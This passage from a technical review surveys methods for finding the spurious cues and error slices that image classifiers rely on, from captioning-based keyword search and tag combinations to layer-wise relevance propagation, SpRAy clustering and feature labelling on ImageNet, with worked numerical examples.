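They also applied it to chest X-rays of patients without fluid around the lungs. The flagged films were blurrier and less bright than the rest, so the researchers checked how the patients had been positioned. Films taken from front to back made up 38% of this class, 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the flagged films. Back-to-front films are usually clearer, but the patient must be well enough to stand. The model may therefore treat the front-to-back position as a sign of illness, although the comparison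 does not establish this.

Both methods choose from prepared phrases. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) introduces Bias-to-Text, which doesn't need them. A captioning model describes every misclassified picture in a class, and a standard program extracts common keywords from the captions. CLIP then scores each keyword by its average similarity to the misclassified pictures minus its average similarity to the correctly classified ones. For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "bird" scored −0.09, because "bird" fits both sets about equally well.

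The keywords revealed patterns that nobody had listed beforehand. On ImageNet, pictures of ants that the model mistook for bees produced the keyword "flower". Pictures of wardrobes from low-income countries produced "cave", because many of the wardrobes stood in dark rooms. For pictures labelled "fly", the keyword "bee" exposed wrong labels, since the pictures did show bees. A keyword can therefore point to a fault in the data as well as in the model.

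Kim and colleagues tried five captioning models, and all five yielded the main keywords, such as "man" for misclassified blond people and "forest" for waterbirds. Only one yielded "rainforest". Kim and colleagues warn that captioners trained on web pictures may describe medical and satellite images poorly. Missing objects are a problem here too, since a caption for an X-ray without a drain is unlikely to mention drains. The keyword "man" identifies the people on whom the classifier fails, but the user has to infer that the classifier associates blond hair with women.

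### Starting with the words

Slicing first works only if pictures that lie close together share something a person can name. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) checked this in *PRIME* on photographs of faces and birds with detailed labels. Some pictures that shared many attributes lay far apart in the embedding space, and some close neighbours had little in common. Chen and colleagues point to the odd descriptions that can result, such as "a photo of setup by banana".

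PRIME starts by running a tagging model over the pictures. It then tries every combination of up to four tags within a class. It keeps a combination if enough pictures have all the tags, the classifier's accuracy on those pictures is well below the class average, and dropping any one tag raises accuracy by a set amount, usually 5 percentage points for a combination of three. One classifier recognised 86% of apes but only 42% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". Its accuracy was higher on pictures with only one or two of these tags.

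The results depend on the tags. HiBug2 uses GPT to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as an animal's pose, clutter behind it or poor lighting. It shows GPT pairs of pictures and asks how they differ and what might make the task difficult. It then settles on a list of possible tags for each attribute and tags every picture.

The number of tag combinations grows very quickly, but HiBug2 can skip most of them. Adding a tag can only keep a group the same size or shrink it, so if just eight pictures show a white bear in snow, no narrower group can reach the minimum of ten. The program starts with single tags, drops the groups that are too small and builds larger combinations only from those that remain. For combinations of four attributes, this was about 510 times faster than trying everything. HiBug2 can't rule out groups by accuracy in the same way,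 because a group with average accuracy can contain a smaller one on which the model fails badly.

The search produces too many groups to read one by one. Chen and colleagues looked for error slices in classifiers of five kinds of bear, counting each group defined by three attributes on which accuracy was more than 20 points below the overall figure. They found 1,086 in ResNet18, an older image network, and 499 in CLIP. ResNet18, for example, confused white teddy bears that held nothing with polar bears.

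Some groups will look like error slices by chance. If a model is right on 80% of pictures and its errors are random, it has about a 3% chance of getting five or fewer right in a group of ten. Among 1,000 such groups, roughly 33 would have scores that low. The real count could vary widely because the groups overlap. A developer should therefore check any promising combination of tags on new pictures. Rezaei and colleagues did this for PRIME and found that the model also did poorly on unseen pictures with the same tags.

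HiBug2 can also propose tag combinations that are missing from the validation data, either by replacing a tag in a known error slice with a similar one or by asking GPT for likely failures. On average, the classifier's performance was 7.6% lower on groups proposed by replacing tags and 18.4% lower on groups suggested by GPT. These proposals partly make up for gaps in the data, but someone still has to obtain pictures of a proposed group to test it.

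### Failures that depend on relations

A list of tags does not always show how objects relate to one another. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" fit both a bicycle behind a person and a person behind a bicycle. This matters in *object detection*, where a model draws a box around each object, and in *segmentation*, where it marks each object's outline. A street scene may contain twenty objects and one error, so a tool also has to identify which object the model got wrong.

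*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states possible failures as full descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model writes some of these from a description of the task alone. For others, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, captions regions of sampled images, and a language model turns details that recur in the captions into hypotheses about failures.

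A vision-language model then looks at each region and answers whether the description fits. Before answering, it assigns a raw score z to each possible word, and the method converts the scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

match = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, the match is 0.88. GH-ESD discards regions with a match of 0.5 or less, ranks the rest and moves a window along the ranking. In each window, it fits a straight line relating errors to match scores, and it keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. The idea is that if hidden bicycles cause errors, a region that fits the description better should be more likely to contain an error. The check rejected "very distant cars", for which the error rate followed no consistent trend.

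Choosing the steepest of many windows could select chance patterns, especially since a window may contain as few as five regions. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which identified the true failure patterns about as well as choosing the steepest window did. The result stayed stable when they corrected for testing many hypotheses.

GH-ESD was evaluated on GESD, a dataset built for this purpose from more than 12,000 public images. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model and defined 42 error slices, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. On the detection slices, GH-ESD's precision-at-10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. GH-ESD returned 102 groups, 74% of which matched a true slice in meaning, while HiBug2 returned 3,666, of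 which 36% matched. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged these matches and had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses.

Most of the performance came from general knowledge. Hypotheses based only on the task description scored 0.62, those based only on the data scored 0.21, and those based on both scored 0.73. The true slices were also patterns that three experts had recognised and written down. A language model is likely to suggest patterns of this kind, so the score is weak evidence about failures that would surprise an expert. Zhang and colleagues also replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer, which removed the scattered errors, belonging to no pattern, that a tool would face on a real model.

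### Networks that predict named concepts

All of these methods use an outside model to describe the pictures. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that these descriptions may have little to do with how the classifier reached its answer. Their method works on a *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "forest background" or "black bill", and then computes the label from those predictions alone. A person can change one concept by hand and see whether the label changes.

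CB-SLICE starts with the examples that the model misclassifies and looks for the concepts that could change its answers. For concept i, let ĉᵢ be the predicted probability that it is present, and let ŷ be the predicted probabilities of the labels. The intervention score is

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · KL(ŷ with cᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · KL(ŷ with cᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model gives "water background" a probability of 60% and "waterbird" 90%. Setting "water background" to absent lowers "waterbird" to 30%, a divergence of 1.03. In the experiments, the final layer receives only a yes or no for each concept, so setting "water background" to present changes nothing. The score is 0.4 × 1.03 = 0.41.

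If the model had given water a probability of 99%, the score would be only 0.01 × 1.03 ≈ 0.01. A concept that the model confidently gets wrong can therefore score low, even if correcting it would fix the label. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class, so some of these concepts may still be kept.

The second step groups the errors. CB-SLICE converts each remaining probability to a logit, log(ĉ / (1 − ĉ)), and fits a Gaussian mixture to the results. It also trains two small classifiers that receive only an example's slice membership. One has to predict the true concepts and the other has to reproduce the model's concept predictions. The method minimises

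L = L_mixture + λ(L_true + L_predicted)

where L_mixture is low when the clusters fit the logits well and the other two terms are low when the small classifiers succeed. A larger λ therefore favours slices whose members share the same mistake, such as small birds that the model describes as medium-sized.

CB-SLICE finds the keywords with a second intervention. It again sets each concept to absent and to present, but now measures how much the example's probability of belonging to the slice changes. It averages this change over the slice and reports the concepts with the largest effect, along with whether the model predicted each one to be present and whether that prediction was correct. The keywords thus explain why the examples are grouped together, but to establish that one of these concepts causes the wrong label, a user still has to change it and check the label.

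This output can separate two kinds of failure. In a test on adding two handwritten digits, one slice contained images in which the model misread the right-hand 3 as a 2. In another slice, it read both digits correctly as 1 but got the sum wrong. Most pairs of 1s in the training data were red and these were not, so the final layer had little training on pairs of 1s in other colors. More examples of unclear 3s would help with the first problem but not the second.

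### Describing pictures or explaining errors

Konforti and colleagues describe a slice of face photographs in which the model had classified women as men. Bias-to-Text proposed the keyword "native" for this slice, and Domino proposed "man". Neither word explains the errors, and "native" could send a developer looking for a problem that does not exist. Eyuboglu and colleagues had already warned that embeddings trained on pictures and text from the web may carry social biases into the descriptions.

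The bird example is stronger. For landbirds that the model mistook for waterbirds, the other methods produced words such as "beach" and "ocean". But the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone could not explain the errors. CB-SLICE pointed to the model's mistakes about the birds' size. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized in the data were waterbirds, so the model was likely to mislabel a landbird it judged to be medium-sized.

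This explanation goes one step further, but it doesn't show why the model predicted the concept. The model may have judged the bird to be medium-sized because of its shape, or because there was a lake behind it. If it relied on the lake, the background would still be the shortcut, acting through a concept that seems unrelated to it. We could distinguish the two cases by changing the background in the picture, but not by changing the concept by hand.

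The remedy also requires someone to choose the concepts in advance and label them across the data, so a failure that depends on a concept missing from the list will get a misleading description or none. For one dataset of cats and dogs, Konforti and colleagues obtained the concept labels from CLIP, which made the explanation depend on an outside model again.

Most classifiers in use are not concept bottleneck models, and training one on the same data produces a different model with different errors. An ordinary network classified 75% of waterbirds on land correctly, while two concept bottleneck models got 48% and 64% right. An explanation of the bottleneck models' errors may therefore not apply to the ordinary network. Konforti and colleagues raise much the same objection to captioners. They note that developers can also build a concept bottleneck on top of an existing network.

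A phrase from an outside model helps a developer locate failures even when the reason for the errors is unknown. If the phrase is "waterbirds in a forest", the developer can collect such pictures and measure the tested model's accuracy on them. Domino can produce such phrases for a model available only through an online service, because all it needs from that model is its answers.

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) works on ordinary classifiers. It trains a mapping from the classifier's embeddings to those of a model like CLIP. For each class, it subtracts the average mapped embedding of the misclassified pictures from that of the correctly classified ones, then searches a collection of captions or medical reports for the sentences closest to the difference. A language model reads these sentences and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. For each attribute, LADDER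 then selects the pictures that match it poorly and checks whether their error rate is at least 10 percentage points above the class's overall rate.

Because LADDER subtracts errors from successes, it can name something that the failures lack. For collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes (the drains). LADDER also starts from the classifier's embeddings, which ties its description more closely to the model than a caption of the picture would be. Like any comparison between different patients, though, this does not prove that the classifier relies on the cue. The cue must also appear in the text, because LADDER can only retrieve sentences from the reports in its collection.

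## Attribution maps and the search for unusual decision strategies

A search that starts from errors cannot find a shortcut that always leads to the right answer. Attribution maps avoid this problem because a developer can compute one for any answer, right or wrong. If a model recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain, a good map of that answer should highlight the drain, even if every patient in the data with a collapsed lung has one.

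### Passing relevance backwards

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output among the parts of the input. A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit multiplies the values of the units below it by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, which in many networks replaces negative totals with 0. LRP goes back through the same connections. It starts with a relevance equal to the output and applies this rule at each layer:

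Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i in the lower layer contributed to unit j, usually the value of i times the weight of the connection. Each unit passes its relevance down in proportion to the contributions it received, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and the pixels' scores add up to the output.

In this invented network, input 1 measures how strongly the edge of a collapsed lung shows on an X-ray, and input 2 measures how strongly a drain shows. The inputs feed two hidden units, A and B.

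| | From the lung edge | From the drain | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 |
| Unit B | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 5 |

The output, a score for "collapsed", is A + 2B = 4 + 10 = 14. Passing this score backwards gives A a relevance of 4 and B a relevance of 10. The two inputs contributed equally to A, so each receives 2 from it. They contributed to B in the ratio 1 to 4, so the lung edge receives 2 and the drain 8. In total, the lung edge has a relevance of 4 and the drain 10, so most of the score came from the drain.

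Real networks also have negative weights, which can produce negative relevance, or evidence against the answer. Positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, and dividing by a total close to 0 would give very large scores. Practical versions of the rule therefore add a small number to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately, and researchers often use different versions in different layers. Choosing different rules gives a somewhat different map of the same answer. The scores in that map may also add up to the output, so a correct total does not prove that the relevance has been distributed correctly.

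Gradient methods instead measure how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. In the invented network, the gradient is 4 for the lung edge and 5 for the drain. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the relevances of 4 and 10. This always works for the basic rule in a simple network like this one, but not for the practical versions. On an X-ray without a drain, the output falls to 4, and LRP assigns all of it to the lung edge. The gradient for the drain is still 5, because adding a drain would still raise the score.

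*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports this difference in networks trained to play Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The gradient maps peaked near the ball, at the positions where its presence would have changed the predicted score the most. LRP highlighted the ball itself. Later in training, LRP also highlighted the tunnel that the networks had learned to dig through the wall, which the gradient maps never highlighted.

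### The horses with a copyright tag

The best-known shortcut found with LRP comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. The classifiers have to identify which of 20 kinds of object a photograph contains. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a Fisher vector classifier and a deep neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the edge patterns in small patches of a photograph and passes the summary to a linear classifier.

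The deep network was better overall, with an average precision of 72% against 60% for the older model. (Average precision measures how well a model ranks the photographs that contain an object above the rest.) On horses, though, the two were almost level, at 82% and 80%. Horses were one of the older model's best classes, so there was no reason to suspect a problem with them from these scores.

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had already used relevance maps to compare the two kinds of model on this dataset and to look for flaws in the data. Researchers found the horse shortcut by reading such maps by hand. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider. For some of the same photographs, the Fisher vector maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The tagged photographs came from one online collection of horse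 pictures and made up about a fifth of the horse images in both the training and test data.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, while the deep network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Because the rest of each picture stayed the same, these edits show that the classifier relied, in the strict sense, on the tag. The edits cover only a few pictures, but they are consistent with results across the test set, where the Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without one, and the deep network did not.

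The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to the questioner's body language. Researchers call a model that gets the right answer from the wrong cue a "Clever Hans" predictor.

Relevance maps can also give reason to doubt a suspected shortcut. Both models did better on horses photographed with a show-jumping hurdle, which suggests that both used the hurdle. The Fisher vector model's maps highlighted it, but the deep network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, which may explain why the deep network did better on them. Erasing the hurdles would test more directly whether the network used them.

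### Sorting the maps by strategy

Reading maps one at a time is slow, and a person can easily miss a pattern that appears in only a few of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps so that a person has to inspect only a few examples from each group. It works on one class at a time:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture in the class.
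2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. The team used a grid of 20 × 20 cells and added up the relevance in each.
3. Link each map to the ones most similar to it, which produces a graph.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph, and cluster the maps using the eigenvectors.
5. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which is a sign of separate groups.
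6. Have a person inspect the unusual groups.

The matrix is the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. W contains a 1 for every pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair, and D records how many links each map has. If each map i receives a number vᵢ, then

vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all links.

This sum is small when linked maps receive similar numbers. If the graph has two groups with no links between them, one group can receive 1 and the other −1, and the sum is exactly 0. The number of eigenvalues equal to 0 is therefore the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which turns some of the zeros into small positive numbers.

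For example, six maps might form two groups of three, with every map linked to the others in its group. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the groups changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The large gap after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups, and the eigenvector for 0.44 has positive entries for one group and negative entries for the other. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of pictures.

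For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, clear gaps appeared after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The four groups corresponded to a horse with a rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in an upright photograph, and a tag in a wide photograph. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, and the tag's position depends on the photograph's shape. When the team clustered the photographs themselves, or the deep network's maps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, as it would for a single group. Only the maps of the Fisher vector classifier, which used the tag, separated the tagged pictures from the rest.

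The researchers already knew about the tag in the horse case, so SpRAy did not discover it. Better evidence for the method is a cue they had missed when they read the maps for all 20 classes by hand. In the deep network's maps for aeroplanes, SpRAy separated a small group with high relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network needed square inputs, so the team had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced a plain blue strip.

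The researchers tested the cue by replacing the padding. Random noise in the strips lowered the aeroplane score the most, while sky blue lowered it much less. In pictures without aeroplanes, plain padding gave higher aeroplane scores than noise or mirrored image content did, especially when the strips were at the top and bottom. The network therefore relied partly on the padding, but mainly on the aeroplanes themselves. A cue this weak might never cause an error in the test set, so a search for errors could miss it.

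### From 20 classes to 1,000

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but ImageNet has 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) automates this step with a score for how well the groups in each class separate. The score is based on the distances between groups relative to the spread within them, averaged over several ways of clustering the maps. A person then inspects the classes with high scores first.

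The highest-ranked classes revealed several odd cues in VGG-16, a standard image network of the time. Some garbage truck images had a watermark in the corner. A group of images labelled "stole" (a kind of shawl) showed mannequins, and the maps highlighted their heads. Carton images had Chinese characters across the middle, and one large group of laptop images showed the same computer drawn from the same angle with different patterns on its lid.

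Anders and colleagues checked the ranking by inspecting the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign that the class contained a suspicious cue. In the other two sets, the score predicted such cues little better than chance. Even some of the lowest-ranked classes contained them, so a low score is no evidence that a class is free of shortcuts.

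A high score doesn't prove there is a shortcut either. For swimming trunks, the two groups that stood out most were good pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't decide the label. The method had no formula for identifying the third group as the problem.

The team also pasted some of the cues into every picture in a test set covering 100 classes. The jigsaw pattern made accuracy collapse, and the Chinese characters also clearly reduced it. The garbage-truck watermark had only a slight effect, which Anders and colleagues found somewhat surprising. A watermark can raise the score of a picture that already shows a garbage truck without being strong enough to make the model mistake a panda for one. An attribution map can therefore identify a real cue that makes little difference to accuracy.

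### Relevance inside the network

SpRAy's dependence on position is a problem for cues that move around. Mannequin heads appear in different places and poses, so their maps may have little in common when compared cell by cell. Anders and colleagues therefore also clustered the relevance of units in the network's intermediate layers, where the representation depends less on exact position. Simple cues in a fixed place, such as the laptop lid or a grey border around mountain bikes, separated best at the input, while the swimming trunks did so at an intermediate layer.

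*Concept relevance propagation*, which Delzer and Bender list alongside LRP among the main attribution methods, follows only the relevance that passes through a chosen unit or group of units inside the network. In the invented network, the relevance that passes through unit B is 2 for the lung edge and 8 for the drain, while the relevance through unit A is split evenly between them. An ordinary map adds the relevance from both units together, but separate maps for each unit suggest that B responds mostly to drains.

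The hidden units' relevances also give each picture a profile, which is (4, 10) for A and B in the example. A program can cluster the profiles within a class and treat the centre of each cluster as a prototype, a typical way of reaching that answer. A picture whose profile is far from every prototype is worth inspecting. Because a profile does not record position, a tag could be the same cue in upright and wide photographs if the same units respond to it, though someone still has to work out what those units respond to.

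### Models trained without class labels

Many classifiers are now small additions to a large model that learned its embeddings without class labels. Such a model has no score for "horse" to divide among the pixels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, instead explained why a model gives two pictures similar embeddings. They used BiLRP, which divides a similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each picture. If Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the embedding of picture x, the similarity is the sum of Φₖ(x) · Φₖ(x′), and the explanation is

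Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

where ⊗ means multiplying every score in the first map by every score in the second.

Suppose the embedding consists of the values of A and B in the invented network, and two X-rays both have the inputs 1 and 2. Their similarity is 4 × 4 + 5 × 5 = 41. The drain contributed 2 to A and 4 to B in each picture, so the pair "drain and drain" accounts for 2 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 20. The pair "lung edge and lung edge" accounts for only 5, and the mixed pairs account for the other 16. So the drain in both X-rays contributes the largest part of their similarity.

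Kauffmann and colleagues applied this to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on its embeddings of chest X-rays from two sources, only one of which included COVID-19 patients. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which weights patients with and without the disease equally, was 88.6%. BiLRP showed that the embeddings of two COVID-19 patients' X-rays were similar largely because both X-rays had writing on them.

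This would explain why the classifier was right about every X-ray from the source without COVID-19 but wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-free X-rays from the other source, though that was only ten of 25 X-rays. The errors fit the maps well, but erasing the writing would be a stronger test of the explanation.

The evidence is stronger for ordinary CLIP, because the researchers changed the pictures. BiLRP highlighted a logo in the corner of two garbage-truck photographs. Adding the logo to every picture in a truck-sorting test lowered CLIP's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, while three other models lost less than one percentage point. After the team removed CLIP's internal features that responded most to text, its accuracy with the logo was 85.0%.

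Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these cues more to the training method than to the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with text, and writing in a picture often helps. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two other models in the study, learn to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the centre is often enough for that. In pictures of people holding fish, the attribution maps for these two models highlighted the people and largely ignored the fish. Such a flaw can affect every classifier later built on the embeddings, whatever its task.

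### Cues without a place

An ordinary attribution map assigns relevance to locations in an image, so it is poorly suited to finding cues such as blur or overall colour. Kauffmann and colleagues encountered this problem with a model that inspects factory products. The model compares a new picture pixel by pixel with pictures of faultless products and reports a defect if the distance is too large. The maps mostly highlighted real defects, but part of the relevance was scattered over the background, where no object explained it.

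They added a step that converts the picture into a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and then converts it back. This leaves the model's answer unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to the waves as well as the pixels. The unexplained part came mostly from the finest patterns, the grain of the picture. When the team switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out this grain, the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input to remove the fine patterns made the model perform almost equally well with either shrinking method.

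*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported faulty strategies in every model of this general kind that it examined. That study compared relevance maps with outlines of the true defects, which can show that relevance is in the wrong place but not which property of the background caused this. The wave patterns did show the property, but only because Kauffmann and colleagues chose to look at fineness of detail. A developer who doesn't know what kind of cue to expect won't know which conversion to use.

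Colour can also disappear from a map because software often adds up the relevance of a pixel's red, green and blue values to draw a single heatmap. Anders and colleagues kept the three values separate when they tested SpRAy on coloured digits, but the method still missed at least one colour that a model had learned to use.

### Judging a highlighted region

Even when a cue is in a specific part of the image, an attribution map doesn't show which property of that part mattered. High relevance on a laptop lid could come from its outline, the pattern printed on it or the plain background around it. A developer can distinguish these possibilities by editing one at a time. The map also doesn't show whether a cue belongs to the task, so someone who knows the subject still has to judge that.

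SpRAy can also miss a shortcut that appears in every image of a class, because it looks for differences between maps. If every collapsed lung in the data has a drain in roughly the same place, the maps may form one large group with no gap between eigenvalues. The drain would still be bright on each map, so a person could find it by looking at a few ordinary examples. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy also struggled when the groups were of very unequal size or the features were complex.

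Lapuschkin and colleagues used a simpler measure to find cues shared by most images of a class. PASCAL VOC includes a box around each object, so they divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the boxes by the average inside. The ratio was high for boats in the Fisher vector classifier, which relied on the water in almost every boat picture and treated the boats themselves as evidence against "boat". The deep network's ratio for boats was much lower. Its ratios were higher for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together, so the relevance outside one object's box may fall on another piece of furniture.

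## Labelling the features inside a network

An attribution map explains one answer at a time. To find out which cues a model uses in general, a developer can go through the network's learned features and judge whether the model should rely on each one. The last layer of an image classifier computes every class score from one shared list of numbers, often about 2,000. If one of those numbers is high whenever a picture contains a bird feeder, and a high value raises the score for "hummingbird", the model may be using the feeder as a shortcut, even if it has never made an error on a hummingbird. The developer has to decide which numbers to inspect and work out what each one responds to.

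### Neurons judged by crowd workers

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had crowd workers judge neurons of a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 neurons just before its last layer. The network had adversarial training, in which it also learns from pictures altered slightly to fool it. Such networks are less accurate, but their neurons more often respond to things a person can recognise.

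For each class, Singla and Feizi calculated every neuron's average contribution to the class score. This contribution is the neuron's mean value over the training images the network assigns to the class, multiplied by the neuron's weight for that class. They kept the five neurons with the largest contributions, so the search did not depend on the network's errors.

The workers saw the five pictures that activated a neuron most, with heatmaps showing where it responded. They also saw copies altered to increase the neuron's activation, which helped when a heatmap covered two things. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires. Five workers then decided whether what the neuron responded to was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The neuron counted as *core* for that class if most chose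 the main object, and as *spurious* if most chose either of the other answers.

The workers judged 1,160 neurons across 232 ImageNet classes and labelled 160 of them, in 93 classes, as spurious. For miniskirts, seat belts and space bars, all five neurons were spurious. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of 5,000 neuron-class pairs were spurious. Each label has to apply to a pair rather than to a neuron alone, because one neuron that seems to respond to mountains is core for "volcano" and spurious for "ski".

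These votes concern one unusual network, so Singla and Feizi also tested ordinary ones. They took the 65 training pictures of a class that most activated a neuron and added random noise where the neuron's heatmap was bright. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Drakes were an extreme case, but over all the classes, noise did about as much harm in spurious regions as in core ones in all four ordinary networks tested.

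Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss properties such as a person's gender, because it depends on cues that a heatmap can highlight. Five neurons per class are also too few for a thorough search, since spurious neurons were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three.

### Features that vary within a class

A cue that appears in only some pictures of a class can have a low average contribution and still decide the answer when it is present. In this invented example, five neurons respond to parts of a hummingbird, and each adds 1 to the score for every hummingbird picture. A sixth neuron responds to feeders, adding 4 to the score in the 15% of pictures that show one and nothing in the rest, so its average contribution is 0.6. That ranks it sixth, too low to be shown to the workers.

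Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for variation instead of a high average. For each class, they multiplied every neuron's value by its weight for the class, which gives a list of contributions ψ(x) for each picture x. They then applied *principal component analysis* to the lists for all training pictures of the class. This finds the direction in which the lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. If ψ̄ is the average list and v is one of these directions, written as a list of length 1, the component adds this much to the class score:

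α(x) = (sum of the entries of v) × (v · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

The class score is the sum of α over all components, plus a term that is the same for every picture. In the invented example, only the feeder neuron varies, so the first component consists of that neuron alone, and the fixed term is the average score, 5.6. For a picture with a feeder, α is 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 and the score is 9. For a picture without one, α is −0.6 and the score is 5.

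Neuhaus and colleagues also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each of the 128 components with the most variation, they started with a plain grey image and changed it within a set limit to maximise α. They kept the ten components per class whose images the network most confidently assigned to that class. A machine learning researcher then marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the five training pictures with the highest α all contained that thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object.

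Each class took about 45 seconds, and all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person reviewed them and rejected 15, leaving 322 components across 233 classes.

The decisive check used new photographs that contained the suspected cue but not the object. For hummingbirds, the team sorted the 9 million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by the α of the feeder component. Among the first 625 that the network classified as hummingbirds, they found 77 that contained no hummingbird but that three ordinary classifiers also labelled "hummingbird". Many of these showed red flowers, which the component also responds to, so the team searched Flickr for more feeders. Two of the pictures showed bees on a feeder, and all four classifiers labelled them "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

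The same check found graffiti that the classifiers labelled "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves that they labelled "koala". These photographs show that the classifiers can give a label when the object is absent. The cause is still slightly uncertain, because a picture of a feeder usually shows a garden too, and the garden could have affected the label. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore used an image generator to add such features to other pictures, and this changed the network's answer.

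The Spurious ImageNet dataset contains 75 pictures for each of 100 features. Each picture shows the feature without the object, and at least two of the four classifiers misclassified it. Because the pictures were selected for these errors, the dataset can't show how often a bird feeder, for example, causes a model to make a mistake. A much smaller test can, because the team chose its pictures without checking any model's predictions. In that test, the adversarially trained network labelled six of ten feeders "hummingbird", eight of ten canal scenes "gondola" and seven of ten US flags "flagpole".

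Spurious ImageNet is more useful for comparing models. It scores them by AUC, here the chance that a model gives a higher class probability to a picture of the class than to a picture with only the spurious feature. Ordinary networks trained on ImageNet alone averaged between 0.75 and 0.88, and pretraining on larger datasets raised the best averages to about 0.92. A model with a high AUC can still mislabel most of the pictures that have only the spurious feature. One strong network had an AUC of 0.93 for quills but labelled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting "quill", because it was only slightly less confident about them than about real quills.

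### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Principal components avoid some of the overlap, but there can be no more of them than there are neurons. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an embedding as a long list of mostly inactive features, has no such limit. An encoder turns the embedding x into the list z, and a decoder uses z to rebuild an approximation x̂. Training minimises

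‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is low when the reconstruction is accurate, and the second is low when few features are active. A common variant drops the second term and sets all but the K largest features to 0. Neither version needs class labels.

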